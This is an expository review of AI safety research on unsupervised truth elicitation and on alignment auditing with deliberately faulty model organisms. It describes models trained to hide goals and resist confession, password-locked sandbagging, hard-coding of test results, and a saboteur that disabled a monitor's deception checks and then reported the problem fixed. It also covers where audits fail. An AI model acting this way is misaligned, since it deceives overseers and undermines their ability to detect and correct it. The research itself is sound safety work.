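Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets flatter these methods in three ways. No other feature is more salient than truth, the training examples contain similar numbers of true and false statements, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack these advantages and compared the following methods, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters:

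| Method | How it judges a statement | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the model directly | None |
| Random few-shot | Adds examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | Adds examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds | None |
| Random probe | Uses a random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS | Uses the probe described above | None |
| PCA | Uses the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" versions differ most | None |
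| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy task only |
| Golden few-shot and supervised probe | Use examples or a probe with correct labels | Hard task |

The last row gives the ceilings. Without them, a low score might only mean that the model doesn't know the answers.

**Features more salient than truth.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because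 it was the most salient.

They found the same problem in data with natural distractions. The LIAR dataset contains political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. With a prompt about whether online comments in the Civil Comments dataset were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. Clearly naming the desired property in the prompt is therefore not enough to make a method find it.

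**Unbalanced training sets.** A developer looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples, which should be a problem for CCS. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting the average of each group then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the mathematics solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better, although by the same argument they should have failed there too.

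The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It was trained on comparisons of numbers, so it didn't need the unbalanced examples. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

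**Questions without an answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as statements about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and opinions something in between. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

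where $G$ and $P$ are the truth scores for mathematics and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose a method gives half the solutions a score of 1 and half a score of −1. If it gives every opinion a 0, its relative confidence is 100%. If it also gives half the opinions a 1 and half a −1, the figure falls to 50%.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect mathematics well. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues describe two causes. Some methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. Others treated opinions as facts, and bootstrapped few-shot labelled all the liberal answers correct. A user who saw only the confident scores could not tell these opinions from facts the model had learned.

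### Combining methods that fail differently

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. The second used labelled easy questions together with unlabelled hard ones, either by training one probe on both or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

Both sometimes helped. On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. But these ensembles did not avoid the competing feature in Civil Comments, and all the new methods were still overconfident about political opinions. On the malicious commands, none of the combinations scored above 0.75 with unbalanced training data, so adding unlabelled hard examples lost the easy-to-hard probe's advantage.

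Combining probes helps only sometimes, which is unsurprising because a vote can't cancel a mistake that most of the probes share. Labels on easy questions can expose a probe that responds to the wrong feature only if that feature doesn't always match the truth on those questions.

These failures count against the methods tested more than against the approach. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and the models had to judge each statement without reasoning first. The jump from 0.67 to 0.87 also shows that results can depend heavily on the model. Still, the ceilings show that much of the missing information was available, and developers should expect the three difficulties in practice. The models also weren't trying to interfere. A method that fails when the prompt includes a professor's opinion needs to improve before anyone relies on it to detect misconduct that people would miss.

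### When people are wrong

The "hard" questions in all these experiments are hard only relative to the easy ones, because the researchers needed known answers to score them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, which people can almost never label reliably, however much effort they put in.

Researchers could try to get around this by measuring performance at several difficulty levels and extending the trend. This can work when the cause of failure stays the same. If a model has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step of a calculation, it will get about 82% of ten-step problems right and 67% of twenty-step problems. From these results, researchers could reasonably predict about 45% for forty steps. But the prediction would fail if longer problems also required a method the model had learned incorrectly.

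A more dangerous change occurs when a method reports what people believe. Suppose a developer has yes-or-no questions at five levels of difficulty. Experts have settled the answers at levels 1 to 4. Level 5 contains the questions the developer cares about, and the experts' shared opinion is right on only 40% of them, though nobody knows this. One method reports what the experts believe. The other reports what the model has worked out for itself, and makes slightly more mistakes at each level. These invented figures show how often each is right:

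| Level | Experts' opinion | Method that reports expert belief | Method that reports the model's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 90% |

The developer can calculate only the first four rows. In those rows the belief method is always ahead, and its lead grows from 2 points to 8. Extending the trend to level 5 gives 100% for the belief method and 90% for the other method. The prediction for the other method is correct, but the one for the belief method is 60 points too high.

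Asking the experts to mark level 5 would make the problem worse, as labelling errors do in the SmartVault example. The belief method, which corresponds to the human simulator, would score 100%. If the other method's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', it would agree with them on only 42% of the questions and look worse than a coin toss.

Neither CCS nor ICM rules out the belief method. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so their beliefs satisfy the consistency rule. Their beliefs also form a pattern that a language model can predict, because it was trained on so much of their writing. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple elicitation methods may fail for this reason in real applications, where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

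Researchers can partly test whether a method finds the truth or only repeats what people believe by using questions where the two are known to differ. TruthfulQA asks such questions about popular misconceptions. A method that does well on it, if the answers have not leaked, is not just repeating popular opinion, but it could still be repeating what well-informed people think. The professor's opinion in the mathematics test is random, so it is easy to separate from the truth. However, the prompt states that opinion, whereas a mistake that experts share would be spread throughout the model's training data.

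Wen and colleagues came closer to the target setting by testing a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the writing. Human readers were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. A method that only copied the readers would have scored about 60%, so this is evidence that elicitation can go beyond human judgment. But the readers did not do much better than guessing. The test would have been harder if they had been confident and wrong, because the model might then have repeated their mistake.

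## What is shown when an audit finds a fault that was trained in on purpose?

Unlike the models in those elicitation experiments, a model in an alignment audit may be hiding something. Auditors investigate it for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic describes how a developer could give a new model to the people who are best at finding hidden goals, and gain some assurance if they find nothing. The amount of assurance depends on how often these people miss a goal that is there. To estimate this, researchers give auditors a model organism, which is a model with a fault trained in on purpose, and see whether they find the fault without being told what it is.

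### Training in the fault and the concealment

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these organisms from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 different faults. Some faults, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. One of the latter is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers put each fault into Llama in two ways. In the first, they told a version of Claude to act out the fault, recorded 3,000 conversations, and fine-tuned Llama on these along with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4. The documents described tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the fault. When a prompt told Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described, although it had seen no examples of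 the behaviour.

Many of these models described their faults when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues got confessions on about 9% of test prompts from models trained on conversations and about 51% from models trained on documents. That would make an audit too easy, so they trained the models further. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers without them. The milder form of this training taught the models only to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

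### Three reasons to build one

*Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) sorts organisms by purpose, because each purpose supports a different claim. Worst-case organisms are meant to make a safety tool's job as hard as possible, so a tool that works on them should also work on a real fault. Natural organisms come from ordinary training with a realistic change, and they support the claim that such training can produce a certain fault. One example is a model that starts to misbehave generally after fine-tuning on one narrow task. Constructed organisms are attempts to build the kind of model that people worry about, by whatever means, to learn how it would behave. Ward would trust a result from constructed organisms more if several of them, built independently, behaved alike.

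Researchers train directly for the fault in both worst-case and constructed organisms. When a reader asked how the two types differ, Ward answered that only the worst-case type has to be difficult and only the constructed type has to be realistic.

Ward counts the AuditBench models as worst cases. *On model organisms* instead compares them to mice bred to develop a human disease. A mouse's liver cancer may differ from the cancers people get, and according to the essay, AuditBench's models are probably not much like a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. This difference matters a great deal unless AuditBench's models are harder to audit than such a model.

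### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, wanted a model with a hidden goal, which is more than a bad habit. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

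1. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing all 52 mistakes.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them.
3. They trained it never to admit why it did so.

The model also exploited the other five mistakes. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five, so Marks and colleagues concluded that this model had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

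Four teams audited the model without knowing how it had been made. VentureBeat reports that three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. After a period of open investigation, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours, then had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours that shared it. The three teams with this access succeeded, and the fourth failed.

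The winning teams all found the documents about reward models in the training data, and could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it. On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until finding one that responded to text about reward models' mistakes.

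Marks and colleagues found the incriminating documents just as well by searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the autoencoder's success doesn't show that it extracted knowledge the model was concealing. The autoencoder had an advantage in another test, in which the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Features for reward models' mistakes were active, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the behaviour. Searching the training data with the recipe would only have found more recipes.

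The game shows that skilled people can find a hidden goal when someone has put a description of it in the training data. Marks and colleagues warn that a real fault may leave no such description. They also advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. There were only four, and the losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which it needed more.

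According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, AI agents later identified the hidden goal without the data by using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. Agents with sparse autoencoders or only black-box tools failed. This improves on the original result, but the model had still learned from documents that explicitly described its goal. Marks acknowledges that these documents may have helped all the techniques in the original study by giving the model a ready-made explanation of its own behaviour. A model that developed a goal without being trained to have it might lack such an explanation.

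In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Their version also exploited mistakes it hadn't been trained to exploit, and it resisted questioning. The original model revealed information about the mistakes in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% when it described the assistant in the third person. In the replication, both techniques worked before the model was trained against confession, but almost never afterwards. One sparse autoencoder feature was active whenever the model exploited a mistake, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor who found this feature would have understood it.

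### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

An AI agent can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, which people can't do. *AuditBench* used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and ran it 16 times on each organism with each set of tools. The agent listed up to ten guesses about the fault at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

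The agent could always chat with the organism. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool:

| Tools | Configurations | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, having it write the user's messages, or having it continue plain text | 3 | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 3 | 51.6–58.0% |
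| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 1 | 30.9% |
| White-box tools | 5 | 22.3% for the worst, and below 51.6% for all |

The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts a network's activations partway through its computation into predicted words), activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words), and two kinds of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour). Steering towards honesty did worst. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

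The averages hide large differences between the organisms. This is how many percentage points the white-box tools added to the success rate of chat alone, on average:

| How the fault was trained in | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The best black-box tools had the same problem. When the second model wrote the plain-text prompts for the target to continue, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of runs with document-trained models. On conversation-trained models that had received the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

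Each tool had 224 runs on each type of organism. If the runs were independent, the difference between two tools would have a standard error of about 4 points. The results are therefore strong evidence that the gains disappeared, but weaker evidence that any tool other than honesty steering did harm.

Some of the successes seem to depend on how the model organism learned its fault. Having the model continue plain text works well when it learned the fault from documents, because those are also plain text. Another fault was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had a model with this fault write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training data contained many such users. The agent then posed as one and found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training against confession. As in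 the 2025 game, the auditor had found a way to see part of the training data. A model that developed a fault in some other way might not produce anything so revealing.

A score on AuditBench also depends on the agent using the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, it never tried. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features in that model for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When an audit fails, a better agent might succeed with the same tool.

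### A saboteur that didn't hide

Anthropic audits its models before release, partly to check that they wouldn't sabotage the company's research. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on three saboteurs and two benign models, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To train the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage work at Anthropic and collected its responses. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and fine-tuned on what was left. They also trained one saboteur on documents that gave it a motive.

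None of the saboteurs had been trained to evade an audit. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It stopped the monitor from checking for deception or self-preservation, then reported that the problem was fixed.

An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. The auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but its overall reports and average scores didn't reveal it, because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often.

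That last problem arose partly because the benign models in the test behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. The automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the test was easier than intended in one respect, because the saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

With so few models, the error rates remain very uncertain. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three, and one that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would have about the same chance of clearing both.

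This organism was an easy case, a saboteur that made no effort to hide. If the audit had missed it, Anthropic would have had little reason to trust the audit with a saboteur that did hide. Passing supports the more limited claim that Treutlein and colleagues make, that the audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly sabotaging the company. They add that it might miss a model that only did slightly worse work than it could, or one that recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over. Catching open sabotage is also little evidence that an audit can catch a model that conceals its behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that automated auditing systems of the kind developers use largely fail on the AuditBench models that were strongly trained not to confess.

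### Models with nothing wrong

The saboteur test included clean models, but the 2025 game and AuditBench did not, so auditors in those two tests could assume that something was wrong. An auditor who reports a hidden goal in every model would never miss one, and neither test could show that this auditor would also report one in a clean model.

False alarms matter because most models a developer audits may be harmless. If 5 of 100 models have a dangerous fault, an audit that catches all five but also flags 40% of the others raises 43 alarms, 38 of them false. The developer would soon stop delaying releases when the audit flags a model.

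AuditBench's scoring adds to this concern because the agent gets ten guesses, and "the model flatters its users" is a reasonable guess about almost any chatbot. An easy null test, like the ones for sparse autoencoders, would be to run the same agent on the original Llama and count how often its ten guesses include flattery or one of the other 13 faults. This would show how much of the 35.5% for chat alone comes from guesses the agent would make anyway.

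*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), shows how badly an audit can go when some of the models are benign. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models to hide their abilities in certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also made three benign models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores. When the auditors couldn't train the models, they classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three benign ones. Even when they could train the models, they classified only two correctly.

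In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a clean partner for each of five faulty models. They tried ten known ways of getting a model to reveal a fault, such as starting its answer for it. The faulty models showed signs of their faults, but the clean partners showed the same signs at indistinguishable rates. Without the partners for comparison, each of these signs would have looked like a successful detection.

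Kane and colleagues also told the pairs apart by fine-tuning a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the fault. The model that already had the fault in hidden form picked it up faster. An auditor who uses this method has to suspect the right kind of fault, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their original model. The original is a less suitable comparison because it had none of these models' extra training, and a tool might react to that training instead of the fault.

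Clean models, those without planted faults, are also useful for training auditors. When Rosu and Wang trained an AI auditor by reinforcement learning, their first reward schemes taught it to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. They changed the rewards, but still had to include clean models to keep false alarms low.

| Test | Faulty models | Clean models | Verdicts on the clean models |
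|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | 1 | 0 | None to give |
| AuditBench | 56 | 0 | None to give |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 | 2 | Both cleared |
| Sandbagging game, before training was allowed | 2 | 3 | All three wrongly flagged |

### Is the organism really the harder case?

The argument for worst-case organisms is attractive because it doesn't require the organism to resemble a real faulty model:

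1. The tool finds the fault in the organism.
2. A real fault would be no harder for this tool to find.
3. So the tool would find a real fault.

Ward's post describes step 2 as a hope. A reader objected that relying on hope is very poor security practice, and that an organism can show that a failure is possible but can never prove that it won't happen. Ward replied that the method requires more than hope, because researchers are supposed to have good reason to believe that the organism is harder.

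I think that is the right standard, but AuditBench doesn't meet it yet.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Their model organisms may therefore be easier to audit than a model whose fault developed more gradually and left more scattered traces.

Difficulty also depends on the tool, and the same model organism can be harder than the real case for one tool and easier for another. Training a model not to confess makes questioning it less useful, but may leave its activations as revealing as before. The password-locked models in the sandbagging game learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it in writing, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought has nothing to find. They may well be a worst case for that monitor. But fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored their full performance, and Taylor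 and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to fix this way. Fine-tuning therefore passed on models that may be easier for it than the real case.

Step 2 is more convincing when a red team trains the organism to evade the tool under test. A model with an accidental fault usually hasn't been trained this way, so there is good reason to expect its fault to be easier to find. This reason is weaker for future models. A red team can teach a model to keep a secret, but it can't give today's models abilities they lack, and a more capable model may find ways to hide a goal that the red team never thought of.

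Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of organism, since nobody knows which kind is closest to a future model. If a tool works on all of them, its success at least doesn't depend on one way of making a faulty model. Such dependence is a real danger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that two organisms can show the same fault equally often and still give different results when researchers test the same tool on them.

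## How much do results depend on how the faulty model was made?

Researchers usually train a model organism on thousands of examples that all concern one fault, whereas a real fault would more likely come from long training on many subjects. Narrow training could make every tool look better than it is. It might also suit some tools better than others, so a benchmark that used only one training method could rank them wrongly.

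### Traces of the training subject

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms built from seven models. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others gave reckless financial advice, favoured cats or hid a secret word in a guessing game. The researchers compared each organism with the model it came from:

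1. They ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fault.
2. They recorded the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens of every passage. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads.)
3. At each position $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all $N$ passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{organism}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

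4. They translated this average difference into tokens. They also added it to the organism's activations while the organism answered unrelated requests.

The average suggests that fine-tuning changed the models even where the training subject did not come up. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to that subject. When the difference was added, the organism that favoured cats answered an unrelated request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a cosy cat coffee.

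An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the organisms had overfitted. Every training example concerned the same subject, so a model could predict the examples better by representing that subject on every input. To test this in three organisms, they took the part of the activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. A tool that depends on such traces may therefore find nothing in a model whose fault came from broad training.

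If uniform training data cause the traces, adding ordinary text should weaken them. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into 40,000 documents about the false facts. Adding one web passage for every ten documents made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means it found only the general subject. But the Llama model in this experiment also learned the false facts less well. A weaker fault leaves less for a tool to find, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from more natural training.

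### One quirk, seven ways of training it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) changed the training while keeping the strength of the fault roughly constant. They used small models of about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes in conversations about food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

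They made seven versions of each quirk. For six of them, they took a model that had finished its normal training and fine-tuned it on one of three kinds of material, either alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data:

- conversations that show the quirk
- documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that contain the quirk indirectly
- pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely

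For the seventh version, called integrated, the researchers changed some of the preference pairs from OLMo 2's original training to agree with the quirk, then repeated that stage of training. OLMo 2's developers have published all of its training data. This method is closer to how a developer might create a fault by accident. With repeat runs and a second base model, Google's Gemma 3, the experiment produced 61 organisms.

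The key control was the strength of the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. These are the rates for OLMo:

| Quirk | Before training | Seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3% | 23–31% |
| Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Submarines | 21% | 73–81% |

A comparison of training methods is hard to interpret unless the models show their faults equally strongly. Suppose training on documents produces a model that mentions submarines in 80% of military conversations, while training on conversations produces one that mentions them in 20%. A tool would probably do better on the document-trained model, but nobody could tell whether the documents had made the quirk more readable or only more frequent. AuditBench found that document-trained models were easier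 to audit than conversation-trained ones, but it did not match how strongly the models showed their faults, so this question remains open.

Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether the quirks appeared outside their intended contexts. On unrelated prompts, the organisms showed them only 0.14% of the time on average. A language model also read samples of each organism's ordinary output and tried to guess the quirk. Its guesses were seldom close, except for the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents. The researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because a quirk that is visible in ordinary output can be found without a white-box tool.

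### What the four tools found

The tools were activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how activations change from layer to layer. Each tool used activations from prompts mostly unrelated to the quirk. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but got little valid signal from them.

Scores varied widely between training methods even though the quirks were equally strong. The integrated versions were usually among the hardest for the oracles and steering. Otherwise, which training methods produced the harder models depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. For the Italian food quirk, the integrated version was not especially hard for the logit lens.

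The researchers also trained 96 further models, called students, mostly on answers that one of the organisms had written. Each student started from a clean copy of the other base model, because a student built on the same model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from hidden signals in unrelated data. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the oracles found them much harder:

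| Models | Quirk correctly identified by activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Directly trained organisms, average | 41.1% |
| Integrated versions | 10.8% |
| Students of trained organisms, average | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO organisms | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because the fine-tuning data have an unnatural style. A student never sees those data and learns the quirk from answers that otherwise resemble the teacher's normal output. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test which features of the data matter. When they changed the source of the data by retraining the submarine models on synthetic data, the quirk was as frequent as before but harder for the tools to find.

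Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with the oracles on OLMo, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made no clear difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing consistently weakened the traces left by training. Their models trained on mixed data sometimes had weaker faults, which could explain part of the disagreement, but traces also faded in models that lost little of what they had learned. Some of the unrelated data in the OLMo experiment also contained many duplicates, so the mixture was less varied than intended.

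The results also depend on whether auditors can compare the faulty model with the original. Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between training methods only when they used the oracles with the original model. Without it, accuracy on the Italian-food models was about the same for every method. Auditors of a new commercial model may not have a version that differs only in lacking the fault.

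A one-billion-parameter model that favors submarines is very different from a capable model that deceives its developers, and the integrated method changes only one late stage of training. The researchers expect faults from earlier stages to be even harder to find. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, which suggests that the differences between methods are not just noise. But they tested this only on the cake models, where the tools generally did poorly and their results had less room to vary.

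### Could the auditor just have asked?

Two organisms can show a fault equally often but differ in how much they reveal when asked about it. If asking is enough to uncover the fault, a white-box tool may appear to succeed only because it prompts the model to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 organisms to control for this.

Each organism makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, it reads a description of a car's ten attributes and decides whether to buy the car. The rule uses one to four of those attributes. The researchers trained a third of the organisms to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give a confident but false reason that names only attributes the rule ignores, and the rest to give decisions without reasons.

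An AI agent saw ten decisions by an organism, sometimes with the output of one tool on those ten cases, and had to predict the organism's decisions on 90 others. These are the percentages it got right:

| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The organism's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
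| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each attribute contributed to a decision, was the only one of these tools to help in all three settings. Asking for reasons was the best method when the reasons were true, but it ranked last when they were false. The averages are uncertain by about two points either way, so asking may be no worse than having no extra information even when the reasons are false. But the false reasons did mislead the agent, which named the irrelevant attributes more often than chance would explain.

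A benchmark made only of organisms with true explanations would therefore recommend asking the model, and would do so for a reason that disappears if a model lies. Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

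$$\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision once everything else is known. If the explanation already gives the complete rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool cannot improve the predictions.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools added so little. For the car decisions, they scored each attribute by the signal it produced in a tool's output. Whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which attribute the text mentioned, whether or not it affected the decision.

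That seems to be a fair criticism of the logit lens, but it assumes that the organisms were otherwise normal models.

### When training damages the model

Wang and colleagues argue that a usable model organism has to meet three criteria. It should show the fault when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability. Its written reasoning and activations should look natural, with no obvious signs of the training when the prompt is unrelated to the fault.

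In tests of 80 Pando organisms that had learned to make car decisions without explanations, conversation quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. The organisms' reasoning on school mathematics problems had also changed enough that another language model could tell it from the original's roughly three times in four. When someone asked one of these organisms to explain a decision, it gave no reason, because it had been trained to answer with a single word.

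Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 organisms with DPO, using the same base model and hidden rules. The new versions were closer to the original in knowledge, conversation and reasoning. The researchers then ran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms whose health had improved most, and the health measures accounted for an extra 25% of the variation. Damage to the models may therefore explain part of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

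A similar pattern appeared in 19 organisms from the Lottery experiment. The logit lens found more signs of the quirk in organisms with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), better conversation (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). Damage might garble the words the logit lens produces, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and the 19 organisms have just three quirks between them.

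### More realistic, yet both harder and easier to read

These results seem to conflict. More realistic training often hid the quirk in the Lottery experiment, but in the work by Wang and colleagues, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in healthier, and therefore more realistic, model organisms.

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, distinguishes two kinds of realism. A model organism has training realism if its fault could have arisen in a developer's normal training process. It has behavioural realism if the finished model still acts like one a developer might release. Integrated training improves training realism, while the health measures mostly concern behavioural realism. A narrow training method can leave extra traces that help one tool and also cause damage that hinders another.

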